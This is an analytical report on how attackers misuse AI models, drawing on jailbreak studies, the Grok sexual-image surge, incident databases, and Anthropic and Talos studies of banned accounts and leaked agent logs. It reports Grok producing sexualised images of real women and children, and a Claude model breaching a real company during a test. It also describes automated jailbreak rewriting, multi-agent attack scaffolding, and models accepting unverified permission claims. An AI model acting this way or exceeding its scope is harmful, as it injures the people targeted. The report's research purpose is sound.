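Software can also automate jailbreaking. After their experiment, Yu and colleagues built a tool in which one AI model rewrote failed jailbreaks and another judged the results. They gave it 766 of their participants' failed attempts, and it made 729 of them work within 100 tries each. A person using such a tool would need no knowledge of jailbreaking. In 2023, Shen and colleagues were already finding websites where users had packaged jailbreaks with models as a kind of service.

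The economic argument supports this reply. If attackers choose the easiest method, a laboratory attack becomes attractive once somebody has turned it into a free program that runs at the click of a button. None of this shows that gradient-based attacks have spread to casual users, but a provider would be unwise to dismiss a laboratory attack just because nobody is using it yet, particularly if the code is public and easy to run.

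### From image forums to ordinary apps

Fake sexual images of real people show how much easier packaging can make misuse. Making a convincing one used to require skill with image-editing software. Image-generating models reduced the skill needed, but many people still found them hard to set up, so they asked others to make the images.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users request such images and others make them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that, in a similar community, the ten most prolific users who posted under a name wrote 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most engagement. About 37% of their posts contained generated material, compared with 10% for other named users, and they were over seven times as likely to post something educational. Members shared the same links to guides whenever they started a new thread. Some wanted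 images of private individuals rather than celebrities.

Jailbreakers divide labour in a similar way, but many of the users here couldn't copy the experts' work by pasting a paragraph. They had to learn the technique, wait for a volunteer or pay for an app, until a mainstream chatbot made that unnecessary at the end of 2025.

### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where anyone could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change it. From late December, large numbers of users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok often produced the image and posted it publicly.

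The requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in the New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The reporters used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

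The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, reached a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies roughly three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone could mean the true number is between about 19,000 and 28,000.

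The non-profit counted men as well as women and included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who consented or people who don't exist. Even the lower estimate is enormous. One of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cite.

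These figures also count images, so they don't show how many people made them. A million people making three images each would produce the same total as a thousand people making 3,000 each. Banning accounts might work well against a thousand people but would be slow against a million.

Few of these users needed a jailbreak. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), a picture and a few words were enough. In January, the news site 404 Media did report on a Telegram channel that repeatedly jailbroke Grok, in an article listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But blocking every known jailbreak would have done little to prevent the millions of images that Grok produced on request. It mattered more which requests xAI allowed and where the results appeared.

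Three years earlier, a person interviewed by Inie and colleagues had pointed out that in a private chat, only the person who asked for something offensive sees it, whereas users can harass other people through a chatbot on social media. Women whose photographs Grok had altered could find the results on the network where they talked to friends and colleagues.

X's response shows that simple restrictions can quickly reduce casual misuse, at least where they apply. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. But non-subscribers could still edit images by other routes, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The following week X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then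 did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X hadn't extended the restrictions to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

The problem continued after the surge. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform. Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A user who says this isn't trying to deceive the model, so a basic refusal should have been enough.

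Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By mid-October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content. The European Commission is also investigating X, and an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

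## What incident databases count and whom they miss

Reporters could count the Grok images because Grok posted them in public. Most misuse happens in private, and outsiders hear of it only when a provider, a security firm, a victim or the police publish something. Several projects collect these publications into databases, but we can't yet use them to tell whether casual users, opportunistic criminals or skilled actors are most common. The databases seldom record what kind of person carried out an attack, and some kinds of attacker are far more likely than others to end up in them.

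### A list of 289 attacks

The most detailed public list of AI-assisted hacking is *AI Hacking Incidents*, which goes back to January 2023. Its aim was to find out how much attackers really use AI, according to *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026). On 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks. Each entry is one operation, so a spying campaign against 30 organisations counts the same as a single fake phone call.

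Miessler grades the entries by how good the evidence of AI use is. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as logs, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a language model. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code comments that a model seems to have written. The other 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim.

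Confirmed attacks include failed ones, such as a 2024 attempt to fool an employee of the password company LastPass with a clone of its chief executive's voice. The grades also depend on who could see the attack. If an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, no provider has logs that could confirm the attack.

In 197 of the attacks, AI only assisted a human. It was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran the attack by itself in 25. There were no attacks of these last two kinds in 2024, but they made up 16% of the total in 2025 and 45% in 2026 so far. Most of the list is hard to cross-check, since 201 entries have only one independent publisher and another 31 come solely from other incident databases.

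The list's headline figures don't sort attackers by type, skill or motive, but the entries' titles allow a rough sort. Of the 27 attacks in 2024, ten involved hackers or fake remote workers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Another ten used cloned voices or faces, mostly of company bosses. The other seven involved malware, fake websites or stolen access to AI models. Five of the government-linked groups appear in February because OpenAI and Microsoft exposed them together, so the monthly count of state hackers depends partly on when companies make announcements.

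Beginners also appear in incident databases. Two entries from early 2025, both labeled only "suspected", concern teenagers in Japan who apparently used AI-written programs against a phone company and an internet café chain.

### Two broader databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover every kind of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, and an incident doesn't need an attacker. Its *AI agent system developers* page, for example, lists a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 4.7, during a security test, got into the systems of a real company that had the same web address as a fictional target.

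The OECD's AI incident monitor automatically collects news articles and uses AI to classify them. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system led to harm to people, property, communities or critical infrastructure, and as a "hazard" if such harm is only plausible.

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor records the attacker's skill. The AI Incident Database lists each AI system's developer and deployer, and for many attacks it lists the deployer only as "hackers". That label covers both a suspected Chinese operation against Taiwan's government and a case where the title mentions only a "threat actor". In another entry, Spain's data protection agency hasn't identified the attacker, the victim, the AI system or the date. The OECD monitor labels incidents by industry, type of harm, affected groups and the task the AI performed, so a fraudster's theft from a bank and an intelligence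 service's could have identical labels.

A database's subject also affects who appears in it. In 2024, Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and its sister organisations published *Generative AI Misuse*, a taxonomy built from about 200 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of these cases took little technical skill. The most common methods were faking a person's likeness and falsifying evidence, often to sway opinion or make money. A list of cyberattacks would leave out many of the people responsible, since a fake video of a politician isn't a hack. But the taxonomy misses people who debug malware in private chats, because journalists don't see that activity as they do fakes made for an audience.

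### When 832 accounts are one incident

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* treats the whole study as one incident. The OECD's AI-written summary also links the misuse to major cryptocurrency hacks, which aren't among Anthropic's listed key findings. *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*, also from the OECD, treats the security firm CrowdStrike's entire annual report as one incident. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) likewise records one incident, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025.

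Suppose an analyst used only two of these entries, the 832 accounts and the Chinese campaign, to estimate how common state hackers are. If the analyst counted each entry as one incident, state hackers would make up half of the total. If the analyst counted accounts instead, they would make up about 1%, assuming the campaign used ten accounts and none of the 832 belonged to a state. Neither figure measures the share of people who are state hackers, because one person can open several accounts and a team can share one. Guru and colleagues also discuss the Chinese group in their study, so the analyst might count it twice.

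Press reports are an even worse unit to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* gathers 34 of them about the Chinese campaign, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). An article that casts doubt on a case therefore adds as much to the count as one that repeats the claims about it.

### Which way the biases push

Better categories would not fix the larger problem, which is that a database can contain only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up.

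Skilled attackers are better at avoiding notice, which makes them look rarer than they are. Investigators often learn the most from careless operators. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 control panels for Cairn, a system that directs AI agents to break into a chosen target. The security company NorForge could study the panels because their operators had left them open to the internet. ExtraHop's *AI cyberattacks in 2026* reports that another firm, Hunt.io, uncovered spying on Thailand's finance ministry after the attackers left hundreds of files exposed online. Neither investigation covers operators who locked their panels and hid their files.

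Miessler's companion list of free software for running hacking agents raises the same difficulty. It covers 154 programs, of which 14 have turned up in real attacks by 26 groups. Attackers may have ignored the other 140, or nobody may have caught the attackers who used them.

Providers, by contrast, publish notable cases, which makes skilled or ambitious attackers look more common. Even the 832 accounts are a selection, because Guru and colleagues kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques. This probably favoured people who did more before Anthropic caught them. The researchers also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they found over the year. A provider that improves its monitoring can therefore appear to face a growing threat even if its users haven't changed.

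Small frauds go unreported, which makes opportunistic criminals look rarer than they are. Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, but TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts the cost of online fraud at roughly seven times that. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $15.9 billion for reported scams, against estimates of more than $500 billion a year. These estimates differ too much to show whether victims report one dollar in seven or less than one in thirty. Even reported frauds rarely become news. The FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, while Miessler's list has 80 attacks for that year.

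Incident databases that compile news will pick up its errors. News coverage favours whatever is new, so it exaggerates AI's role, especially the number of attacks that AI runs by itself. In May 2026 the telecoms company Verizon published its annual study of data breaches. The press release, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that 31% of breaches began with someone exploiting a software flaw "in an AI world". That figure includes every such breach, whether or not the attacker used AI, but the headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credited AI with helping hackers in 31% of breaches. Three days after the release, Thailand's national cyber response team repeated the mistake in ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials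 in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) makes a similar mistake in its title.

Miessler's list shows a rise in AI-run attacks, and some of that rise is surely real, because agents have become much more capable since 2024. But security firms also have more reason to write about an attack that an agent ran than about another phishing email that a chatbot polished.

Unequal chances of detection can reverse the ranking of two groups, as these invented numbers show.

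| Attackers | Real number | Chance of entering the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty fraudsters | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| State-backed groups | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Careful intruders | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Careless intruders | 100 | 40% | 40 |

In this example, the database has twice as many entries for state-backed groups as for petty fraudsters, although the fraudsters outnumber the groups 200 to one. It also has more entries for careless intruders than for careful ones, although there are three times as many careful ones. Dividing each number of entries by its detection rate would correct the distortion, but nobody knows the real rates, and the result is very sensitive to them. If fraudsters' chance of entering the database were 1% instead of 0.1%, their ten entries would imply 1,000 fraudsters rather than 10,000.

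### What breach and crime figures add

Verizon's study comes closest to a proper count of attackers, although it covers only attacks on organisations and wasn't designed to count attacks that used AI. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supply cases in a common format that has a field for who was responsible. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents from roughly the year to October 2025. Over 22,000 were confirmed breaches, meaning data reached someone unauthorised.

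Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) attributes 88% of the attacks to outsiders. Organised criminals accounted for 87% of the outsiders and state-affiliated groups for 15%, with some overlap. In Miessler's list, ten of the 27 entries for 2024, or 37%, involved government-linked attackers. The share may be higher there because state groups took up AI sooner than criminals did, or because AI companies were keener to expose them. Twenty-seven cases are also too few to give a precise share.

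The mix of attackers varies widely by type of victim. Espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities but 3% in finance, and every breach at a small or medium-sized business had a financial motive. If Verizon's contributors worked mainly for utilities, espionage would appear to be the main motive for breaches overall.

Verizon also worked with Anthropic on an analysis of 793 attackers banned from Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, notes that the study rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. The attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods, and for the median technique, investigators already knew of 55 pieces of malware that did the same thing. This is good evidence that the attackers in Anthropic's published case studies are far from typical of those it catches. It provides little evidence about people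 who avoid being caught, and the ratings measure risk, which is different from skill.

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites a separate IBM study that found attackers used AI in a quarter of breaches, up 56% from IBM's 2025 figure. If the same share of Verizon's 22,000 breaches involved AI, that would be about 5,500 breaches, or nearly 70 for each attack on Miessler's list for 2025. This is only a rough indication of how much the public record leaves out, because the two studies use different samples and victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the email that fooled them. Public lists of ordinary attacks are also longer than Miessler's. Hackmageddon's *1-15 August 2026 Cyber Attacks Timeline* (2026) has 108 attacks in fifteen days, most of them cybercrime, while Miessler's list has averaged about eight per fifteen days this year.

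Some official crime figures count AI-related losses separately. The FBI's total for 2025 was $893 million, about 4% of all the online losses that Americans reported. *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026) suggests that investment fraud accounts for most of it. But the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, relies on victims to come forward and to realise that AI was involved. A man who believes a cloned voice was his grandson's won't report it as AI fraud. The figures also count complaints rather than criminals, so a gang that cheats 500 people could generate 500 complaints.

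Another official source, a national hotline for tips about child sexual exploitation, suggests how much misuse the hacking lists leave out by design. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) describes a rise in tips linked to generative AI from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. This doesn't show that the number of offenders grew 85-fold, because several tips can concern the same image or offender, and many don't establish what AI did.

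### Better ways to count attackers

Providers could estimate how common casual misuse and fraud are by checking a random sample of accounts, instead of only those that trigger an alarm. If reviewers found fraud in 200 of 100,000 sampled accounts, the provider could estimate that about 0.2% of all its accounts were fraudulent. Reviewers would still miss some well-disguised fraud, but the estimate wouldn't depend on which cases were newsworthy.

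If state groups held 50 of a provider's 500 million accounts, a random sample of 100,000 would probably include none of them. A method biologists use to count fish could work better. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose a provider identifies 40 state groups in a year, security firms working separately identify 30, and 12 groups are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100 groups. The two lists contain 58 different groups between them, so about 42 would remain undiscovered.

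The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a group more likely to be on the other. But companies share tips, and a group that hides well from one investigator probably hides well from the next. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 100 would be closer to a minimum. The 57 attacks on Miessler's list with two or more independent publishers can't simply replace the overlap, because one publisher's report may have prompted another's.

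Governments could survey random households about fraud losses they never reported. Police could then link cases through shared bank accounts and phone numbers to estimate how many gangs were responsible.

All these counts would need to use the same categories. Databases could add fields for the type of attacker, how many people took part and what they could do before they had a model, and allow "unknown" as an answer. Providers could publish the total number of accounts they ban in each category and explain how they chose the cases they describe in detail.

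## Whether an attacker's skill still predicts the danger

Providers can't investigate every suspicious account, so they have to guess which users are dangerous. Investigators have traditionally looked for technical skill, but two studies from the summer of 2026 reached different conclusions about whether that still works. In June, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning getting a model to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. In August, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published a study of attackers' own records of their work with AI models and found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps.

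If Anthropic is right, investigators should urgently look at an account whose user writes clumsy prompts but wants help inside a company's network. Talos's view implies that this user will probably fail, so investigators could reasonably start with someone more competent.

### How Anthropic scored the accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarised what the user had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attack techniques under 14 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting in, avoiding detection or copying data out. The accounts produced 13,873 matches, covering 482 different techniques and all 14 tactics.

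Anthropic then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of helping with the harm, and access through a programming interface or coding agent |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential damage, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

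Claude graded each user's technical skill from the prompts and the record of tools used. The grade depended on how much expertise the work required, how well the user handled it and whether the tools were custom-made.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the score is zero if any of them is missing. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Anthropic wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, and some do even when one factor is missing. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would score this user zero because they have no malicious intent, but a provider would still want to know about the program.

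The drawback is that someone can get a high score without having attacked anybody. Someone with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 60, well above the study's average of 46.8. Guru and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case of misuse is rather than predictions of whether an attack will work.

### What went with a high score

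Most of the 832 attackers used Claude for preparation, with 560 using it to write malware and about 65% using it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score nearly as well.

Skill was a weak guide to how dangerous an attacker was. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru and colleagues also removed the skill grade from the score and compared it with the remainder. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques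 an attacker used was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

The way attackers reached the model made no detectable difference to their scores either. Four-fifths of them misused Claude Code. Attackers who used only the chat page had similar scores to those who used only coding agents, even though the formula gives coding agents extra points. Either the bonus is small or the chat users scored higher on other parts of the formula.

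GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group that ran many copies of Claude Code at once, received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's danger to its scaffolding, which let Claude chain the techniques together and decide what to try next.

The share of attackers at medium risk or higher also rose, from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Nearly all of this increase must have been from low to medium risk, since fewer than 1% of attackers were at high or critical risk in an earlier version of the data, which Munera described.

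### What Talos found in attackers' logs

Coding agents log the user's prompts on the user's own computer. Talos collected logs from machines running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor. Attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Nick Biasini of Talos told the news site Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Talos could therefore see how attackers used several companies' models. It also recovered stolen data, error messages and finished programs from some of the machines, so it could better judge whether an attack worked than Anthropic usually can.

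Two people who used AI to look for software flaws show the difference skill made. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the model written instructions about which systems it could test, how to check a suspected flaw, what evidence to save and how much the client paid for each kind of finding. The model helped produce more than 40 documented findings, each with a draft report. The other, probably a novice hoping for similar rewards, asked for serious flaws of every kind at once and urged the model to be creative. This user grew frustrated with the results but had no suggestions about where to look.

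Another novice, who seemed to know little about programming, got a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The tool worked well enough to connect to hijacked devices, and the novice apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. But after producing the basic tool, the model began treating the requests as suspicious, and the novice had to argue for every repair.

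At the other extreme, Talos describes Hephaestus, a system that divided each break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents. It could go from researching a target to establishing lasting access without human action. Its operators ran several campaigns over a few months and broke into multiple organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Other advanced users had built systems that repeatedly found previously unknown flaws, which the users could report or sell.

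Several people were skilled at one thing and weak at another. One ran a bulk email operation and knew a great deal about how email providers limit suspicious senders, but needed a model to do nearly all the programming. The resulting platform could handle tens of millions of records but failed constantly. The feature that proves where a message came from was broken for the whole period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually restricted the mail. Talos thinks AI significantly expanded what this person could do.

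Attackers with limited skill can still do harm. A French speaker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, turned public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and source code. Some of the system's features didn't work as advertised, but it still collected data from 54 of the 9,180 possible targets on its list, or about 0.6%.

One case fits Anthropic's conclusion better than Talos's own. A Chinese-speaking operator usually gave a model only a goal and an occasional hint, and the model took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found a way to watch recordings from other people's surveillance cameras. When the operator asked it to take over a server through a much harder attack, it failed. The operator contributed little to either attempt, so the target's difficulty seems to have mattered more than the operator's skill.

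### Why safeguards rarely stopped them

Talos found that safeguards gave little protection on any of the models it examined, even though the attackers used no sophisticated tricks. Many said they owned the target system or had permission to test it, and the model often accepted this. In the bulk email case, a model described the plan as close to phishing, then dropped its objection after one unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

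Models did refuse some requests. One refused to make a fake staff form for stealing passwords and to attack a live website without written authorisation. Biasini told Axios he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that models have to support professional security testers, who make many of the same requests as attackers.

The logs probably make safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are. Someone who gives up after the first refusal leaves a short log with no crime in it, which is unlikely to become a case study. Forum members often complained that safeguards had blocked them. They may also have made openly criminal requests more often, while someone using a coding agent can usually present a request as ordinary security work.

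If a false claim of permission is enough to get past a model's safeguards, an attacker needs no technical skill for that step. Skill matters later, when the code breaks or the target is unusual. A provider that is less careful with users who seem incompetent is relying on their attacks to fail for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

### How both findings can be true

Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts ask a model to help them move through a network they have broken into, and Anthropic's formula gives all 200 a score of 56. If five novices and 40 experts succeed, skill would be unrelated to the score, but experts would be eight times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's study examines something like the score, while Talos's examines something closer to success.

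Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that skill affects success in ordinary work. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well each user understood the task. Other classifiers judged whether the user had succeeded and looked for firm evidence, such as the finished code passing its tests. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher.

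The difference was larger in sessions that ran into trouble. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions, compared with 15% for experts. Novices also abandoned 19% of theirs without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Talos saw something similar, as did AWS in the notes of the FortiGate operator, who got stuck whenever a plan failed.

Most of these people were presumably doing lawful work, so we can't draw precise conclusions about crime from the percentages. Breaking into a network also differs from fixing a company's website because the victim may be trying to stop it. But most of the banned attackers used the same product, and there is no obvious reason why expertise would affect the results honest users get from it but not the results criminals get.

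In the study, knowledge of the problem also mattered more than a background in programming. People in software jobs had a verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. The bulk emailer fits this pattern, having known the email business well enough to direct a model that did the coding. Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and becoming an expert added little. A criminal may therefore need only a working knowledge of networks to get much of what a model can offer. That makes Talos's finding less reassuring, because far more people have a working knowledge than have deep expertise.

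In all three studies, the user's skill is hard to separate from the model's. Talos rated the French speaker partly on the quality of code that AI had helped to write. If a model writes poor code for a competent person, an analyst may mistake that person for a beginner, and skill will seem more closely tied to results than it is. Conversely, when Claude grades a banned user, it may give a high skill grade to a beginner whose model produced impressive custom tools, which would blur the difference between beginners and experts. Random grading errors would also weaken the correlation.

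### What the correlation leaves out

The figure of 0.28 compares a skill grade with the other components of one company's index, which include how clearly a user showed malicious intent and what damage might follow. None of them measures how many break-ins succeeded. A skilled attacker who disguises a request well may score lower because the malicious intent is less clear.

The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. A beginner who asked for one bad script and left probably isn't among the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, so the beginners who are included are likely to be unusually active or alarming. Among everyone who misuses Claude, skill might predict the score considerably better. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball but a poor guide to which professionals score the most points, because short players reach that level only if they are exceptional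 in other ways.

Guru and colleagues also recalculated the score without skill. The six highest-ranked attackers stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. This is good evidence that the skill grade alone didn't put those six at the top, but weaker evidence that skill is unimportant. Skill is one of several factors in a component worth 35 of the score's 100 points, so removing it could hardly have changed most rankings much.

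The rise from 33% to 56% could also come from a small change in scores, because Anthropic sorts scores into tiers and a small change can push many accounts over a boundary. For example, if the medium tier began at 45 and 23% of accounts scored between 40 and 44, a five-point increase for every account would produce the whole rise.

Some of the change was probably real. In the second half of the year, attackers used Claude more for finding accounts inside a victim's network (up 8.9%) and copying data out automatically (up 6.2%), and less for building tools (down 12%) and phishing (down 8.6%). Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill asking for help with live attacks. But the same pattern could appear if Anthropic had mainly become better at detecting people who were already inside a network.

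Talos's evidence has different gaps. The attackers it studied were careless enough to leave their logs exposed, and careful ones might get better or worse results from AI. Talos describes a large collection of logs but gives few counts, so its cases can't show what share of novices failed or how many experts did no better with AI than without it. Talos may also have picked the cases with the sharpest contrasts, since those are the most interesting to read.

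### Whether scaffolding matters more than skill

The claim that scaffolding now matters more than skill starts from the sound observation that attackers' requests no longer distinguish the most dangerous people, because nearly everyone asks for the same familiar techniques. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in the earlier version of the data, which Anthropic shared with Verizon, involved uncommon techniques. Verizon warned that this assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published.

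Anthropic therefore proposes looking at scaffolding, which it calls the "more durable differentiator". Its main example is GTG-1002, which used ordinary techniques but had an unusual system for combining them. But the group is a poor example of danger without skill. Its score of 100 required full marks in every part, including the first, which takes technical skill into account, so Claude must have graded the group as highly skilled. Klein, who co-wrote the study, had also called building the group's software the hardest part of the operation.

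The study doesn't test the claim on the other accounts. When Anthropic did the matching, ATT&CK had no entries for an agent that runs an attack by itself, so the 13,873 matches couldn't show which attackers had built one. The closest measure in the data is the type of access, which made no difference to the score. The best predictor was lateral movement, which is a technique. Guru and colleagues may still be right about scaffolding, but they infer it largely from one case, GTG-1002, which also differed from most of the others in having state backing and government targets.

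Talos's cases suggest that scaffolding and skill often go together. A Turkish speaker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, wanted one AI to direct several AI workers on different servers. Talos found no sign that the system ever worked. The same person still made money by mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with as many as 582 connected at once. That operation relied mainly on default and weak passwords, and Talos couldn't link AI directly to its tools. A Spanish speaker had more success, building an agent with its own memory and standing instructions. The agent went through a list of apps, found real flaws and copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

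Ordinary users show a similar link. In the study of Claude Code sessions, a prompt from an expert typically led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a prompt from a novice. People who understand a task seem able to hand over more of it at a time. If skilled attackers build better scaffolding, their skill still makes them more dangerous, even if the scaffolding is the more direct cause.

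That link would weaken if beginners could use scaffolding built by others, and this has already started. In September, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free software now reproduces much of the scaffolding. The attacker in Google's six-hour case also needed little to assemble a team of agents. These developments are better evidence that skill is becoming less important than the 832 accounts are.

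They also give reason to doubt that scaffolding will keep distinguishing the most dangerous attackers. If anyone can download it, a provider that finds it on an account learns little about the person using it. In June, Anthropic similarly warned that the techniques of high-risk attackers were spreading to everyone else. Custom scaffolding might remain informative for longer, but models are increasingly able to build that too.

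Scaffolding is probably still a better sign of danger than clever prompts or a long list of techniques when a provider is deciding which account to investigate first. An agent that can run unattended might attack hundreds of organisations before an investigator looks at the account. However, the evidence still favours skill as a predictor of whether the agent will get into a well-defended organisation.

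### What data would decide

An experiment with a neglected network and a patched one could also test Anthropic's claim that orchestration has replaced skill. Researchers would give some of the beginners and some of the experts scaffolding that could run several stages of an attack. If the beginners with scaffolding did as well as the experts with it, Anthropic would be right. If the experts did much better, particularly against the patched network, scaffolding would be multiplying their skill instead of replacing it.

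Talos could run a simpler test with the logs it already has. One group of analysts would rate each user's skill from the early prompts, and a second group, without seeing those ratings, would record the outcomes. Talos could then publish the totals for all the logs, including the unremarkable ones.

Anthropic could test how much of the rise in risk came from better detection by running its current detection system on similar random samples of accounts from early 2025 and early 2026 and comparing the results. It could also publish the average score for each part of the index in both periods. An increase mainly in actual damage would be much more worrying than one mainly in potential damage.

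Scaffolding has become easier to record consistently since the June study. On 13 October, MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to its catalogue, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). If the new entries cover agents that choose their own next steps, Anthropic could mark which of the 832 accounts used such agents and check whether their use predicts harm better than skill does.

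## How much models help beginners in controlled trials

A controlled trial directly tests uplift, or how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give some people a model, withhold it from others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Chat logs, banned accounts and incident lists don't allow this comparison because they can't show what attackers would have managed without a model.

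### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers should assign the model at random. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest might all choose the model, and researchers would credit it with successes those people would have had anyway. The control group goes without the model but keeps ordinary internet access, because a real attacker would have it. The researchers also choose an outcome in advance, such as finishing the task, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

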